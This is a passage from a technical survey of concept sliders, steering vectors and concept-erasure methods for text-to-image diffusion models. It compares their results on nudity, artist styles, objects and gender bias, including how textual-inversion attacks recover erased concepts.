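FreeSliders preserved the original picture better than trained sliders. Its advantage in range is small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.8. The smoothness score seems uninformative, since it hardly varies between methods. For lipstick, Prompt-to-Prompt had a range of zero but still scored 0.30, close to the 0.27 of a trained slider that did change the picture.

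Ezra and colleagues choose the scales automatically. They try values up to 16, divide the CLIP similarity by the LPIPS distance from the original, and take the largest scale at which this ratio stays above a threshold. They include LPIPS because a badly degraded image can still get a high CLIP score. They then space the intermediate scales so that the CLIP similarity rises evenly. In their example of a smile, the useful range extended to 8, while the usual evaluation stops at 3. With the automatic scales, the average range of trained sliders rose from 1.60 to 2.54, although for lipstick it fell from 1.22 to 0.11. A scale that suits one concept may therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

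### Many sliders from one prompt

A concept slider requires someone to name the attribute first. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, start from a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and look for the main ways in which the model varies its pictures. They generate about 5,000 images with different starting noise, convert them to CLIP vectors, and run a principal component analysis. For each component $v_i$, they train a LoRA to minimise

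$$1-\cos(\Delta\phi_i,v_i)$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change that the LoRA causes in the image's CLIP vector. Finding 64 directions took under two hours on one graphics processor, using a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only four denoising steps.

The components are orthogonal in CLIP space, so each slider should change something different, but the weight changes need not be orthogonal. The loss depends only on the direction of the change in CLIP space, not its length, so moving two sliders by the same amount can produce changes of very different sizes.

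*SliderSpace* mainly tests variety, whereas *FreeSliders* tests smoothness and preservation. For each image, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues switched on three of 32 sliders at random. The images differed more from one another than those of the unedited model, while their CLIP similarity to the prompt stayed about the same. People judged the slider images more diverse in 72.4% of comparisons. The CLIP result is a loose check on preservation, because a picture of a different monster would still match a prompt for a monster.

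For art, they decomposed "artwork in the style of a famous artist" into 64 directions. Images made with random combinations of these sliders were closer, by FID, to images generated from 4,388 artists' names than were images made with 64 hand-specified concept sliders. The decomposed sliders are useful for exploring what a model can draw, but there may be no single slider for a particular painter whose style someone wants to erase.

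### Running a slider backwards

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues didn't test whether a slider at a negative scale stops the model from generating a concept named in the prompt. A lower CLIP score on a neutral prompt doesn't show whether it does.

In *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt reversal in general. They trained a LoRA to switch on a lamp in a photograph of a room. During training, they ran it at scales $+s$ and $-s$ on the same input and divided the difference between the predictions by $2s$, which cancels the $h$ term in the expansion above. They also trained this direction to have opposite effects on lit and unlit versions of the same room.

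However, they train a second LoRA to switch a lamp off. Bright light can wash out shadows and the colours of materials, so the model has to fill in details that the photograph no longer shows. This argument is based on what the task requires, not on a test showing that a negative scale fails. A similar argument applies to removing nudity, where the model has to invent clothes. It also fits the earlier h-space result that adding a learned "anti-sexual" vector worked better than subtracting a "sexual" one.

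Training a LoRA to erase a concept and applying it at a positive scale avoids the extrapolation, but users must still choose the strength. *SACE* (2026) tested this in a visual autoregressive model, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens instead of denoising it. The best scale was 5 for nudity and 3 for Van Gogh with one version of the erasure method ESD, and 4 and 1 with another. Higher scales ruined the images. *Obliviate* (2026) found a similar trade-off in other autoregressive models. Strengthening the negative guidance in the training target improved erasure but made FID much worse in one model. The exact numbers may not apply to diffusion models, which work differently.

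### Subtracting a task vector

Task-vector erasure reverses a weight change on purpose. One fine-tunes the model to draw the unwanted concept, takes the difference between the new and old weights, and subtracts a multiple of it from the original:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}},\qquad \theta_{\text{erased}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}-\alpha\tau$$

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*. They fine-tuned the U-Net for 1,000 steps on 30 pictures of the concept, half of them generated and half from the web. Every picture had an empty caption, so the weight change does not depend on the concept's name. Many other methods train on the name and may therefore only block prompts that resemble it. For example, after ESD erased Van Gogh, embeddings far from "Van Gogh" still produced his style.

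Fine-tuning reduces the model's error when it denoises pictures of the concept. Moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction should increase that error. But the procedure doesn't specify what the model should draw instead, and general damage to the model would increase the error too.

Pham and colleagues first tested the idea on a small model that draws handwritten digits. Its "prompt" is a list of eight numbers, so they could search a grid covering the whole prompt space. They erased the digit 0 from one copy by training it to draw other digits when asked for a 0, and from another by subtracting a task vector. Given the normal prompt for 0, the two models drew a 0 only 1.4% and 0.4% of the time, respectively. But a search of 390,625 prompts, using five values for each number, found some that made the retrained model draw a 0 with very high probability. The search was much less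 successful on the task-vector model. This is good evidence that subtracting the task vector removed the digit, because the search didn't depend on guessing which prompts an attacker would try, but the model was tiny and the grid was coarse.

An exhaustive search is impossible in Stable Diffusion, so the evaluation used Concept Inversion, an attack that applies textual inversion to the edited model to recover the erased concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object, averaged over ten objects.

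| Method | Prompt with the object's name | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | not tested |
| Task vector | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |

ESD and UCE almost completely stopped the object from appearing when the prompt named it, but the model could still generate it. This is clear evidence that the methods had not removed the concept from the model.

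The task-vector result is harder to interpret because the learned embedding worked less well than typing the object's name. For French horns, the name still produced a recognisable horn in 26.1% of images, while the learned embedding never did. The attack missed an object the model could still draw, so its 0.2% success rate can't be an upper bound on how often the model can produce these objects. The task vector greatly weakened these concepts, but for French horns, churches and several other objects it did not remove them.

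At some low values of the strength $\alpha$, the concept's name no longer produced the concept, but Concept Inversion still did. To choose a safer value, Pham and colleagues find 100 embeddings that produce the concept in the original model, at varying distances from its name. They measure the highest CLIP similarity between the concept and any image that the edited model generates from these embeddings or from the name. With fewer than five embeddings, this score could be low even though a new attack still succeeded.

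Higher strengths also damage unrelated concepts. Pham and colleagues measured this by the average CLIP similarity for six prompts (two artists, two objects and two actors). Leaving some blocks of the U-Net unedited reduced the damage, though the best blocks to leave unedited differed between concepts. Six prompts are too few to show what else the model has lost, especially among concepts closely related to the erased one.

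This damage could also explain why the attack failed. If the edited model responds poorly to new embeddings in general, Concept Inversion would fail even if the model still contained the concept. Running the same attack on a retained concept would help tell the two explanations apart. The case for removal would be much stronger if, after French horns were erased, a learned embedding could still produce a garbage truck but none could produce a French horn.

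## Steering vectors that suppress a concept during sampling

Steering vectors can be more selective than a slider or a task vector, which changes the weights by the same amount for every picture, because the sampler can estimate how much of a concept each patch of the unfinished picture contains and subtract accordingly. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) does this at the outputs of the cross-attention layers, where information from the prompt reaches the image patches. It needs no training, only pairs of prompts.

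### How CASteer works

To erase Snoopy, Gaintseva and colleagues use 50 pairs such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). For nudity, they combine 15 descriptions of people with 14 contexts, which gives 210 pairs such as "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach". The model generates both images of a pair from the same starting noise. For each layer and denoising step, the method averages the cross-attention outputs over all patches and all pairs, giving a mean $m^+$ with the concept and a mean $m^-$ without it. The steering vector is their difference, scaled to length 1:

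$$s=\frac{m^+-m^-}{\|m^+-m^-\|}$$

(The paper prints the squared length in the denominator, but its argument about strength, described below, needs a vector of length 1.)

During generation, each patch has its own cross-attention output $c$, and the method replaces it with

$$c'=c-\beta\,(s\cdot c)\,s$$

The dot product $s\cdot c$ estimates how much of the concept the patch contains. In one example from Stable Diffusion XL, it was high at the first denoising step in the patches where Snoopy would appear, and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or a dog.

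Subtracting the same amount, $2s$, from every patch worked much less well than the dot-product version. It lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy in Stable Diffusion 1.4 only from 78.5 to 72.7, compared with 45.8 for the dot-product version. With the nudity vector, it also raised FID on COCO captions from 14.0 to 55.3, compared with 13.3 for the dot-product version.

The method steers every cross-attention layer, because steering any single one had a negligible effect. In Stable Diffusion XL, steering the last 36 layers was enough to remove Van Gogh's style, but not Snoopy. Steering the keys and values worked less well than steering the outputs. Steering outside cross-attention badly distorted the images. Zaleska and colleagues did steer self-attention successfully, perhaps because they chose only a few layers and started later.

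Gaintseva and colleagues also prove that, for small changes, the best possible edit to the cross-attention outputs is at least as good as the best possible edit to the prompt embedding. This is because any output shift caused by a small change to the embedding can also be made directly, and editing the outputs directly usually allows other shifts too. But CASteer can only move a patch along one fixed line per layer and step, so the theorem doesn't show that it must outperform a method such as SAFREE.

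### Projection and reflection

Suppose a patch's output is $c=(3,4)$ and the steering vector is $s=(1,0)$, so the dot product is 3. Strength $\beta=1$ gives $(0,4)$, which is the projection described earlier. Strength $\beta=2$, the paper's default, gives $(-3,4)$, the mirror image of $c$.

The reflection keeps the vector's length at 5, while the projection shortens it to 4. Gaintseva and colleagues chose strength 2, the reflection, for this reason, arguing that it leaves the information orthogonal to $s$ intact. The projection also leaves that information intact, since the second coordinate is 4 either way. Unlike the projection, the reflection gives the patch a component of −3 along the concept direction.

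Reflection destroys no information. A second reflection turns $(-3,4)$ back into $(3,4)$, whereas the projected vector $(0,4)$ could have come from $(3,4)$, $(7,4)$ or any other vector with the same second coordinate. A linear probe could recover the concept from the reflected activations as well as before if the sign of one weight were changed, so reflection doesn't provide linear guardedness. Reflection suppresses a concept only because later layers respond differently to positive and negative values. A later layer that used the square of the first coordinate would get 9 both before and after reflection.

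The paper also uses reflection to swap concepts. Reflecting along a vector that points from "pear" to "apple" makes the model draw a pear when the prompt is for an apple. Erasing nudity at strength 2 is the same operation, with a vector that points from the absence of nudity to nudity.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested several steering strengths on Stable Diffusion XL and on SANA, a diffusion transformer with cross-attention. The table shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet detected in images generated from the I2P prompts.

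| Model | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 282 | 86 | 27 | 16 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, clipped | 282 | 89 | 26 | 13 | 10 |
| SANA | 91 | 20 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| SANA, clipped | 91 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In Stable Diffusion XL, projecting out the nudity vector at every cross-attention layer left 30% of the nudity detections, and reflection left about 10%. This may be because the vector captures only part of the concept, and reflection compensates for the rest by pushing the component along the vector past zero.

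The direction could also be adequate, but zero could be the wrong target value. If neutral patches averaged −2 along $s$ and patches with nudity averaged 4, projection would set both to 0, a third of the way from neutral to nude. An edit that moved each patch to the neutral average along $s$ would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

### What clipping changes

A patch that doesn't contain the concept may have a negative component along $s$. Reflection without clipping turns $(-3,4)$ into $(3,4)$, which might add the concept. Clipping avoids this by subtracting $\max(\beta\,s\cdot c,\,0)\,s$, which still turns $(3,4)$ into $(-3,4)$ but leaves $(-3,4)$ unchanged.

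The results for SANA support this account. Raising the strength from 2 to 4 increased detections from 9 to 21 without clipping, but detections stayed at 2 with clipping.

Clipping also makes the edit irreversible, because both $(3,4)$ and $(-3,4)$ become $(-3,4)$. The clipped edit is nonlinear, so developers can't merge it into a weight matrix, although they can merge the unclipped one.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

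The table shows the main results. NudeNet counted the body parts. For the seven kinds of inappropriate content, the paper's text names both Q16 and NudeNet, but its table caption names only Q16. GPT-4o judged the artists' styles.

| Measure | No steering | CASteer | CASteer, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts, I2P | 646 | 12 | 7 |
| Inappropriate images, all seven categories | 48.9% | 28.9% | 25.6% |
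| Violence | 46.3% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| Hate | 44.2% | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| Sexual content | 60.2% | 23.0% | 20.7% |
| Van Gogh's style recognised | 95% | 35% | 25% |
| Four other famous artists recognised | 95% | 88% | 86% |
| Kelly McKernan's style recognised | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Four other modern artists recognised | 83% | 80% | 81% |

The nudity result is still strong without feet, bellies and armpits, which make up 342 of the original 646 detections. CASteer reduced the other 304 to 9, or to 7 with clipping. SAeUron, which finds its directions with a sparse autoencoder, was the best of the other methods compared and left 18 detections across all categories. CASteer also did little damage to ordinary images. With clipping, FID on COCO captions improved from 14.0 to 13.0, and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 31.1.

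Clipped CASteer has only a small lead on inappropriate content in general. With it, 25.6% of images were still flagged, compared with 27.0% for Receler, a method that trains small added modules. Receler did slightly better on violence, hate, harassment and self-harm.

The style results are less certain than they look in the table. GPT-4o's scores for the two erased artists are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 images per artist, so McKernan's 5% may be a single image. The comparison with SAFREE may also be unfair. The *CASteer* paper takes SAFREE's scores from Yoon and colleagues, whose test had five candidate artists, while in CASteer's own test GPT-4o answered yes or no about a single artist.

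Gaintseva and colleagues also tested indirect prompts, such as "a mouse from Disneyland", after erasing Mickey Mouse. They compared CASteer with SPM, an erasure method that uses small adapters. People thought CASteer had removed more of Mickey in 84% of comparisons and SPM had in 2%. This is good evidence that CASteer does more than block a name, but it doesn't show how well the method would resist an automated search for prompts that bring Mickey back.

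### Steering a transformer without cross-attention

FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers, so CASteer can't be applied to it directly. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers the text tokens instead. FLUX.1 has 19 blocks in which text and image tokens attend to one another but remain separate, and SHIFT edits the text tokens as they leave each of these blocks.

The edit has to come after the block because the block outputs $X+R$, the sum of its input $X$ and the update $R$ it computes, and the input can already contain the concept. Let $X^+$ and $R^+$ come from a prompt with the concept, and $X^-$ and $R^-$ from the same prompt without it. Correcting only the update gives $X^++R^-$, which still contains the concept in $X^+$, whereas correcting the output gives $X^-+R^-$.

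CASteer averages over all positions, but SHIFT computes a separate mean difference for each of the 512 text positions. The sampler scales each difference to length 1 and subtracts $\alpha$ times the resulting vector $v$, then restores the token's original length. The strength is

$$\alpha=\gamma\,g\,\eta,\qquad \eta\approx\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a setting and $g$ is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and of the concept's name, clipped to the range 0 to 0.15. A linear classifier on the block's text tokens estimates the probability $p$ that the concept is present. The value of $\eta$ is 1 when $p=0.5$ and 9 when $p=0.9$, and the method caps it at 20. If a prompt has no similarity to the concept, the method doesn't steer its text tokens in the blocks. The steering strength doesn't depend on how far an individual token already points along $v$.

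SHIFT also steers the single CLIP vector that FLUX.1 uses to summarise the prompt. Building a nudity edit from 135 prompt pairs took about 16 minutes on one GPU.

On FLUX.1-schnell, which is distilled to generate an image in four steps, SHIFT reduced NudeNet detections on I2P from 612 to 105, compared with 342 for the best of the other methods. Detections of exposed breasts and genitals fell from 200 to 34, and the CLIP score on COCO captions barely changed (31.59 to 31.50). Removing the similarity factor $g$ and increasing the strength reduced total detections to 52 but lowered the CLIP score to 30.84. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, SHIFT reduced detections from 267 to 29.

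The early steps matter most here too. Steering only the first two of the four steps lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.0 to 18.8, almost the same as steering all four (18.7). Steering only the last two lowered it to 26.5. (These scores seem to be the cosine similarity multiplied by 100, and those in *CASteer* by 250.) The larger effect of the early steps may be why vectors from the first step work for the whole process. Vectors from FLUX.1-schnell also worked on FLUX.1-dev, the slower version, where they left 156 detections, compared with 152 for FLUX.1-dev's own vectors.

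Because $g$ depends on the prompt, SHIFT could act as a filter for certain words. To check this on FLUX.1-dev, Konovalova and colleagues separated the 72 I2P prompts that mention nudity in some form from the 4,631 that don't. They estimate that detections fell by 90% in the first group and 73% in the second, so the method still works on indirect prompts, though less well.

Small objects were harder to remove. Two people checked 120 images per object without knowing which ones were steered, so the results avoid the errors of an automatic detector. At the highest strength tested, the share of images with glasses fell from 93% to 52%, with hats from 90% to 48%, and with smiles from 72% to 47%.

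### Can one averaged vector hold a concept?

CASteer removed about 99% of nudity detections on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only about half of the inappropriate images across seven categories. This is probably because a single vector can represent nudity, which looks fairly consistent across images, but not hate or harassment, which have no fixed appearance. Adding the word "hate" to "a boy, playing guitar" may mostly produce an angry face, so a vector derived from that change would poorly represent other hateful images.

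But the two tests also used different detectors. Q16's false positive rate of about 9% makes the contrast look larger, though it can't explain all of the remaining 25.6%. SHIFT's evaluation counts an image as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or if NudeNet finds any exposed part, including feet. By that rule, 40.6% of unsteered FLUX.1-schnell images were inappropriate. Figures for Q16 alone work out at about 24%. The 612 NudeNet detections could add at most 13 percentage points, so some other difference between the tests, perhaps image resolution, must also contribute.

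The vectors also differed. For the seven categories, Gaintseva and colleagues used the average of the categories' vectors, although an appendix lists eleven words instead of seven. The effect of averaging depends on the angles between the vectors. If all seven were orthogonal, each would have a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt7\approx0.38$ with their average. A patch with a component of 1 along one of them would still have a component of $1-2/7\approx0.71$ after reflection, so most of the concept would remain.

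Konovalova and colleagues found that the directions for six kinds of inappropriate content in FLUX.1-schnell were far from orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89. If the same held for all seven vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the component of 1 would become about −0.80, and averaging would do little harm. But the similarity could come partly from the prompts, because all six directions came from adding a comma and a word to the same 135 descriptions of people. The directions for objects were quite different, and they came from prompts of another form. Adding harmless words to the same descriptions would show how much of the similarity comes from the format.

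SHIFT can also suppress all seven categories together, with a separate direction and strength for each. This reduced the overall share of inappropriate images from 40.6% to 14.0%, and the share for violence from 36.0% to 7.7%. If the directions are nearly parallel, their sum mostly pushes along one shared direction, so SHIFT may do better than a method that uses an average vector only because it steers more strongly. The model and the rest of the method also differ, so these results don't establish that separate vectors work better than an average.

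There is better evidence that averaging over token positions weakens suppression. In a variant of SHIFT that steers the attention outputs, using a separate vector for each position lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.3 to 15.9. At the same strength, the average of those vectors lowered it only to 22.8. The weights of a linear classifier lowered it to 23.9, so the averaged mean-difference vector did only slightly better than the classifier in this test. Separate vectors also changed pictures of most other characters more, so part of their advantage may come from a stronger edit overall.

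A fairer test of CASteer would apply the nudity vector alone to sexual prompts and score the images with Q16, then do the same with a violence vector on violent prompts. Gaintseva and colleagues erased nudity and Snoopy together, using two vectors they had made orthogonal, and suppressed each concept almost as much as when they erased it alone. They didn't report the same experiment for the seven categories.

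### Using the same vectors to reduce bias

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) uses CASteer's vectors to balance attributes that the prompt leaves open, such as the gender of "a doctor". Simply adding a randomly chosen "male" or "female" vector can override a prompt that specifies the gender, and the vector can mix with signals already in the activations.

EquiSteer therefore first checks whether the prompt specifies an attribute. For each attribute, it finds the largest dot product between the attribute's vector and any patch, at one layer and at the first denoising step. The threshold is halfway between the average maximum for prompts that name the attribute and the average for prompts that don't. If these averages were 10 and 4, the threshold would be 7. CASteer's clipping uses a threshold of zero, so the strongest patch would count as containing the attribute in both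 cases. If any attribute's maximum exceeds its threshold, EquiSteer generates the image without steering.

Otherwise, EquiSteer projects out the subspace spanned by all the attribute vectors, then adds back the vector for the chosen attribute. The added amount matches the typical dot product at that layer for prompts that name the attribute.

The evaluation covered eight professions with 1,000 images each. The gap is the average distance of the gender shares from 50%, so its maximum is 0.5. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap fell from 0.403 to 0.051, compared with 0.244 for the h-space vectors of Li and colleagues. The share of male nurses rose from 0.7% to 43.2%. The gap also fell from 0.381 to 0.075 in Stable Diffusion XL and from 0.473 to 0.097 in SANA.

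Adding the steps one at a time shows what each contributes:

| Version | Gap for open prompts | Correct gender for "male" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector | 0.165 | 88% |
| Project out, then add | 0.095 | 73% |
| Check the prompt, project out, then add | 0.051 | 99.5% |

Projecting out the old attribute made adding the new one more effective, presumably because less of the old one remained to interfere. This is weaker evidence than a test of erasure would be, because EquiSteer immediately adds a replacement, so the model doesn't have to draw a person with no apparent gender.

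Steering for eyeglasses is closer to erasure, since one of the two targets is a face without them. The prompt "a man with no eyeglasses" can still produce glasses, so Gaintseva and colleagues subtract the eyeglasses vector instead of adding a vector for their absence. The gap fell from 0.270 to 0.085 in Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 0.234 to 0.175 in SANA. EquiSteer also did less well in SANA on prompts with more than one person, where the gender gap fell from 0.295 to 0.155. The check applies to the whole image, so EquiSteer can't leave one person unchanged while steering another.

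## One direction, a subspace or a curve

Most of the methods so far edit one direction at a time, but EquiSteer projects out the span of several. If a concept takes up more than one dimension, removing a single direction leaves part of it behind. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) uses probability theory to derive an upper limit on the number of dimensions a concept takes up, under conditions that real concepts may not meet.

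### Concepts as subspaces of the score

The vectors in this theory are scores. For a prompt $x$ and a noisy image $y$, the score is

$$s[x](y)=\nabla_y\log p(y\mid x)$$

The score is the direction in which a small change to the image raises its probability under the prompt fastest. The network's noise estimate is the score multiplied by a factor that depends only on the denoising step, so an ordinary diffusion model supplies scores without further training.

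Suppose $Z$ is a concept to change, such as style, and $W$ is one to keep, such as content. The image is *causally separable* with respect to the two if it splits into a part $Y_Z$ that depends only on the style, a part $Y_W$ that depends only on the content, and a remainder $\xi$ that depends on neither:

$$Y=g(Y_Z,Y_W,\xi),\qquad p(y_Z,y_W,\xi\mid z,w)=p(y_Z\mid z)\,p(y_W\mid w)\,p(\xi)$$

Here $g$ is an invertible, differentiable function that combines the parts. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score is the sum of a style term, a content term and a term that depends on neither. If two prompts differ only in style, their scores differ only in the style term. At each noisy image, these differences span a subspace, which represents the concept.

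If a concept such as style has $L$ possible values, its subspace has at most $L-1$ dimensions, so a concept with two values needs only one direction. When a prompt doesn't specify the style, its score is a weighted average of the $L$ individual styles' scores, with weights that sum to 1. Any difference between two prompts' scores is therefore a linear combination of the $L-1$ differences between the first style's score and each of the others.

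This limit is generous for a concept with many values. It becomes tighter if the concept consists of separate parts, each of which affects its own aspect of the image. If part $k$ has $L_k$ values, the subspace has at most

$$\sum_k (L_k-1)$$

dimensions. Suppose a style combines one of four palettes, one of three kinds of brushwork and one of three textures. There are 36 combinations, so the general limit is 35 dimensions, but the additive limit is only $3+2+2=7$. The condition is demanding, though. In Van Gogh's paintings, strokes of different colours lie side by side, so it is hard to say where the palette ends and the brushwork begins.

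To edit an image, Wang and colleagues replace the score's component in the concept subspace with the component from another prompt. If $P$ projects onto the subspace, the new score is

$$s_{\text{edit}}=(I-P)\,s[x_{\text{orig}}]+P\,s[x_{\text{new}}]$$

To find the subspace for style, they used prompts that named 28 styles and kept the leading singular vectors of the score differences. They tested the edit on 49 unlikely combinations of style and content, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting. Ten people compared the results with those of two alternatives: naming the style in the prompt, and adding the style's score without projecting. The raters preferred the projected edit in 48% of cases and each alternative in 16%, and rejected all three in the other 20%.

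### Limits of the bound

By this argument, a concept with two values, such as smiling or not smiling, needs only one direction. But that direction is specific to a single noisy image at a single denoising step, so the argument doesn't support erasing the concept with one fixed vector. Suppose the same face is on the left in one picture and on the right in another. A smile changes different cells of the latent in each picture, so the two score differences are orthogonal. A fixed subspace needs two dimensions to work for both pictures, and 20 to work for 20 such positions.

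CASteer avoids this particular problem by steering each patch separately. But it steers cross-attention outputs, and Wang and colleagues warn that their limits depend on the structure of the score and may not hold for other representations.

Their edit also replaces a concept's value rather than removing the concept. Dropping the term $P\,s[x_{\text{new}}]$ would project the concept out, but the sampler would then remove no noise along those directions, which is not the same as drawing a picture without a style. In one of their examples, using "male" as a negative prompt for "a portrait of a king" still produced a man, while the replacement edit, with the value taken from "female", succeeded.

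The proof also shows that the style and content terms are additive, but it doesn't show that they are orthogonal, so projecting out the style subspace can remove some of the content term.

### Three styles in a plane

Suppose a layer represents three styles, A, B and C, at $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The differences from A, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, span two dimensions, which is the most that differences among three styles can span.

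Projecting out the first difference sets the first coordinate to zero. A and B are then both at $(0,0)$, so later layers cannot distinguish them, but C is still at $(0,2)$ and is as easy to recognise as before. Someone who tested the edit only on A and B would think it had erased style altogether.

A more natural choice for erasing C is the mean difference between C and the other two styles, $(0,2)-(1,0)=(-1,2)$. Projecting that out moves A, B and C to $(0,0)$, $(1.6,0.8)$ and $(0.8,0.4)$. C is now halfway between A and B, so no linear predictor can pick it out. But a later layer that responds to middle values still can if the images of each style form tight clusters.

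Projecting out both differences moves all three styles to the origin. It also removes everything else that the layer stores in that plane.

### When one concept changes how another looks

Causal separability fails when the appearance of one concept depends on the value of another. Wang and colleagues give the example of sex and species. Male deer have antlers and men don't, so no part of the image shows sex independently of species. They computed a sex direction by subtracting the score for "a doe on the grass" from the score for "a buck on the grass". When they tried to use this direction to turn a portrait of a nurse into a portrait of a man, the edit failed.

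This is a single example, and the failure may have another cause. The method computes the scores for both deer prompts on a noisy portrait of a nurse, where the network's estimates for deer may be poor. Still, the result agrees with the tests on vision encoders described earlier, in which many directions did not carry over from one group of images to another.

Treating every combination as a value of one larger concept avoids the problem but requires more dimensions. Two species and two sexes make four combinations, which can take up to three dimensions. Ten species and two sexes make twenty combinations, which can take up to 19. Nudity could likewise need more dimensions if it looks different in photographs, oil paintings and cartoons.

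### Levels that do not lie on a line

The levels of an attribute can span fewer than the maximum of $L-1$ dimensions. Five levels of hair curliness, for example, could span four dimensions or all lie on one line. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this in FLUX.1 with ten attributes, each at five levels. For curliness, the levels were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. Other attributes included age, beard length, weather and the phase of the moon. They generated images of all five levels from the same starting noise and prompt template, and recorded the vector of 3,072 numbers that one transformer block added to each image patch.

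They measured how far each level's average vector lay from the line between the two endpoints. This residual is 0 if the displacement from the first level lies along the line and 1 if it is orthogonal to the line. The residual exceeded 0.4 at every intermediate level of every attribute, and typically exceeded 0.7. They computed the line from one set of images, measured the residual on another, and corrected for noise in the averages, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the result.

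The paper concludes that at best 30% of the displacement to an intermediate level lies along the line. That figure depends on how the paper defines the residual, which it does only in words. It calls the residual a norm, which suggests a ratio of lengths. A residual of 0.7 would then leave $\sqrt{1-0.7^2}\approx0.71$ of the length along the line, not 0.3. If the residual is instead a share of the squared length, 30% is correct for a residual of 0.7, but a residual of 0.4 would leave 60%.

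To illustrate such numbers, suppose a concept follows the arch $(u,\,1-u^2)$ from $(-1,0)$ through $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ as $u$ goes from −1 to 1. The displacement from the start to the midpoint is $(1,1)$, which points 45 degrees away from the line between the endpoints. Its residual is 0.71 as a ratio of lengths, or 0.5 as a share of squared length. Although the midpoint is far from the line between the endpoints, a straight-line trend accounts for 79% of the variance of points spaced evenly in $u$.

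The curves Butt and colleagues fitted were also mostly linear. The non-linear share reached 25% for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression. Their method, KANSteer, gives each activation a position on the curve and steers by changing that position, so the steering vector depends on where the activation starts. The table shows how much of the variation between levels the fit left unexplained in individual image patches held out from fitting.

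| Model | Unexplained by a line | Unexplained by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, one step | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, four steps | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The curve was fitted to one-step images and reused for the other two settings. It recovered about a quarter of what the line missed in the one-step setting and about a tenth in the other two, so curvature explains only a small part of the line's poor fit. Both the line and the curve describe each patch by a single position along the concept, although making hair curlier presumably changes a patch of hair differently from a patch of shirt. Using several dimensions, or a direction that depends on the patch, might improve the fit more than the curve does.

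The choice of levels may also exaggerate the curvature. For the butterfly, the levels were a caterpillar, a hanging caterpillar, a chrysalis, an emerging butterfly and a butterfly with spread wings. These are different objects, so there was little reason to expect them to lie on a line. Beard length is a fairer test, but its intermediate levels were also well off the line.

KANSteer was still better at changing images gradually. With a linear direction, hair tended to stay straight and then turn curly all at once. On one-step FLUX.1-schnell, KANSteer's curve raised a CLIP measure of whether the image changed in the intended direction from 0.108 to 0.170 and improved FID from 47.9 to 28.6.

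The study doesn't test erasure, which only has to prevent unwanted levels of an attribute, not produce convincing intermediate ones. But the arch suggests how curvature could make erasure incomplete. Projecting out the line between its endpoints moves both endpoints to $(0,0)$ and leaves the midpoint at $(0,1)$. An edit based on straight and coily hair could similarly make their representations alike in the input to later layers, while leaving the representation of wavy hair unchanged.

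Butt and colleagues came closest to testing removal when they checked their choice of block. When they deleted everything the block added to the image, the picture no longer showed the requested level. Deleting the block's output in only the 1% of patches with the largest activations had no visible effect. The full deletion shows that the block is necessary for these attributes, but not how few dimensions it would have been enough to delete for the same effect.

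### How many learned embeddings cover a concept

In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) begin with an experiment closer to that question. They used textual inversion to learn an embedding for a concept in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then erased it with Concept Ablation, which retrains the model to draw a general class (a cat) when the prompt asks for a specific member (Grumpy Cat). Other embeddings from late in the same textual inversion run, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the erased embedding, stopped working too. But running textual inversion again on the edited model produced an embedding that brought the concept back, and its similarity to the earlier ones was only 0.3 to 0.4.

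They repeated this cycle to collect a series of embeddings that all produced the concept. Once the subspace included the first three, later embeddings had an average cosine similarity above 0.6 with their projections onto it. Enlarging the subspace never lowers this number for a given embedding, but a subspace spanned by three random directions in a 768-dimensional space would give only about 0.06.

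They then erased either the first two or the first three embeddings, using the retraining stage of STEREO, an earlier method. Concept Inversion, the textual-inversion attack described in the section on sliders, recovered the concept 85% of the time after two embeddings were erased and 3% after three. Embeddings from later rounds also stopped working, although some still carried recognisable features of the concept.

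In another experiment, they computed one embedding as close as possible to all three of the learned ones. Erasing it with Concept Ablation disabled all three, but a new attack on the edited model still succeeded. The single vector therefore captured the salient part of the concept, which was enough to suppress every known example, but not the whole concept. Testing the edit only on the three known embeddings would not have revealed this.

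### Moving a subspace instead of deleting it

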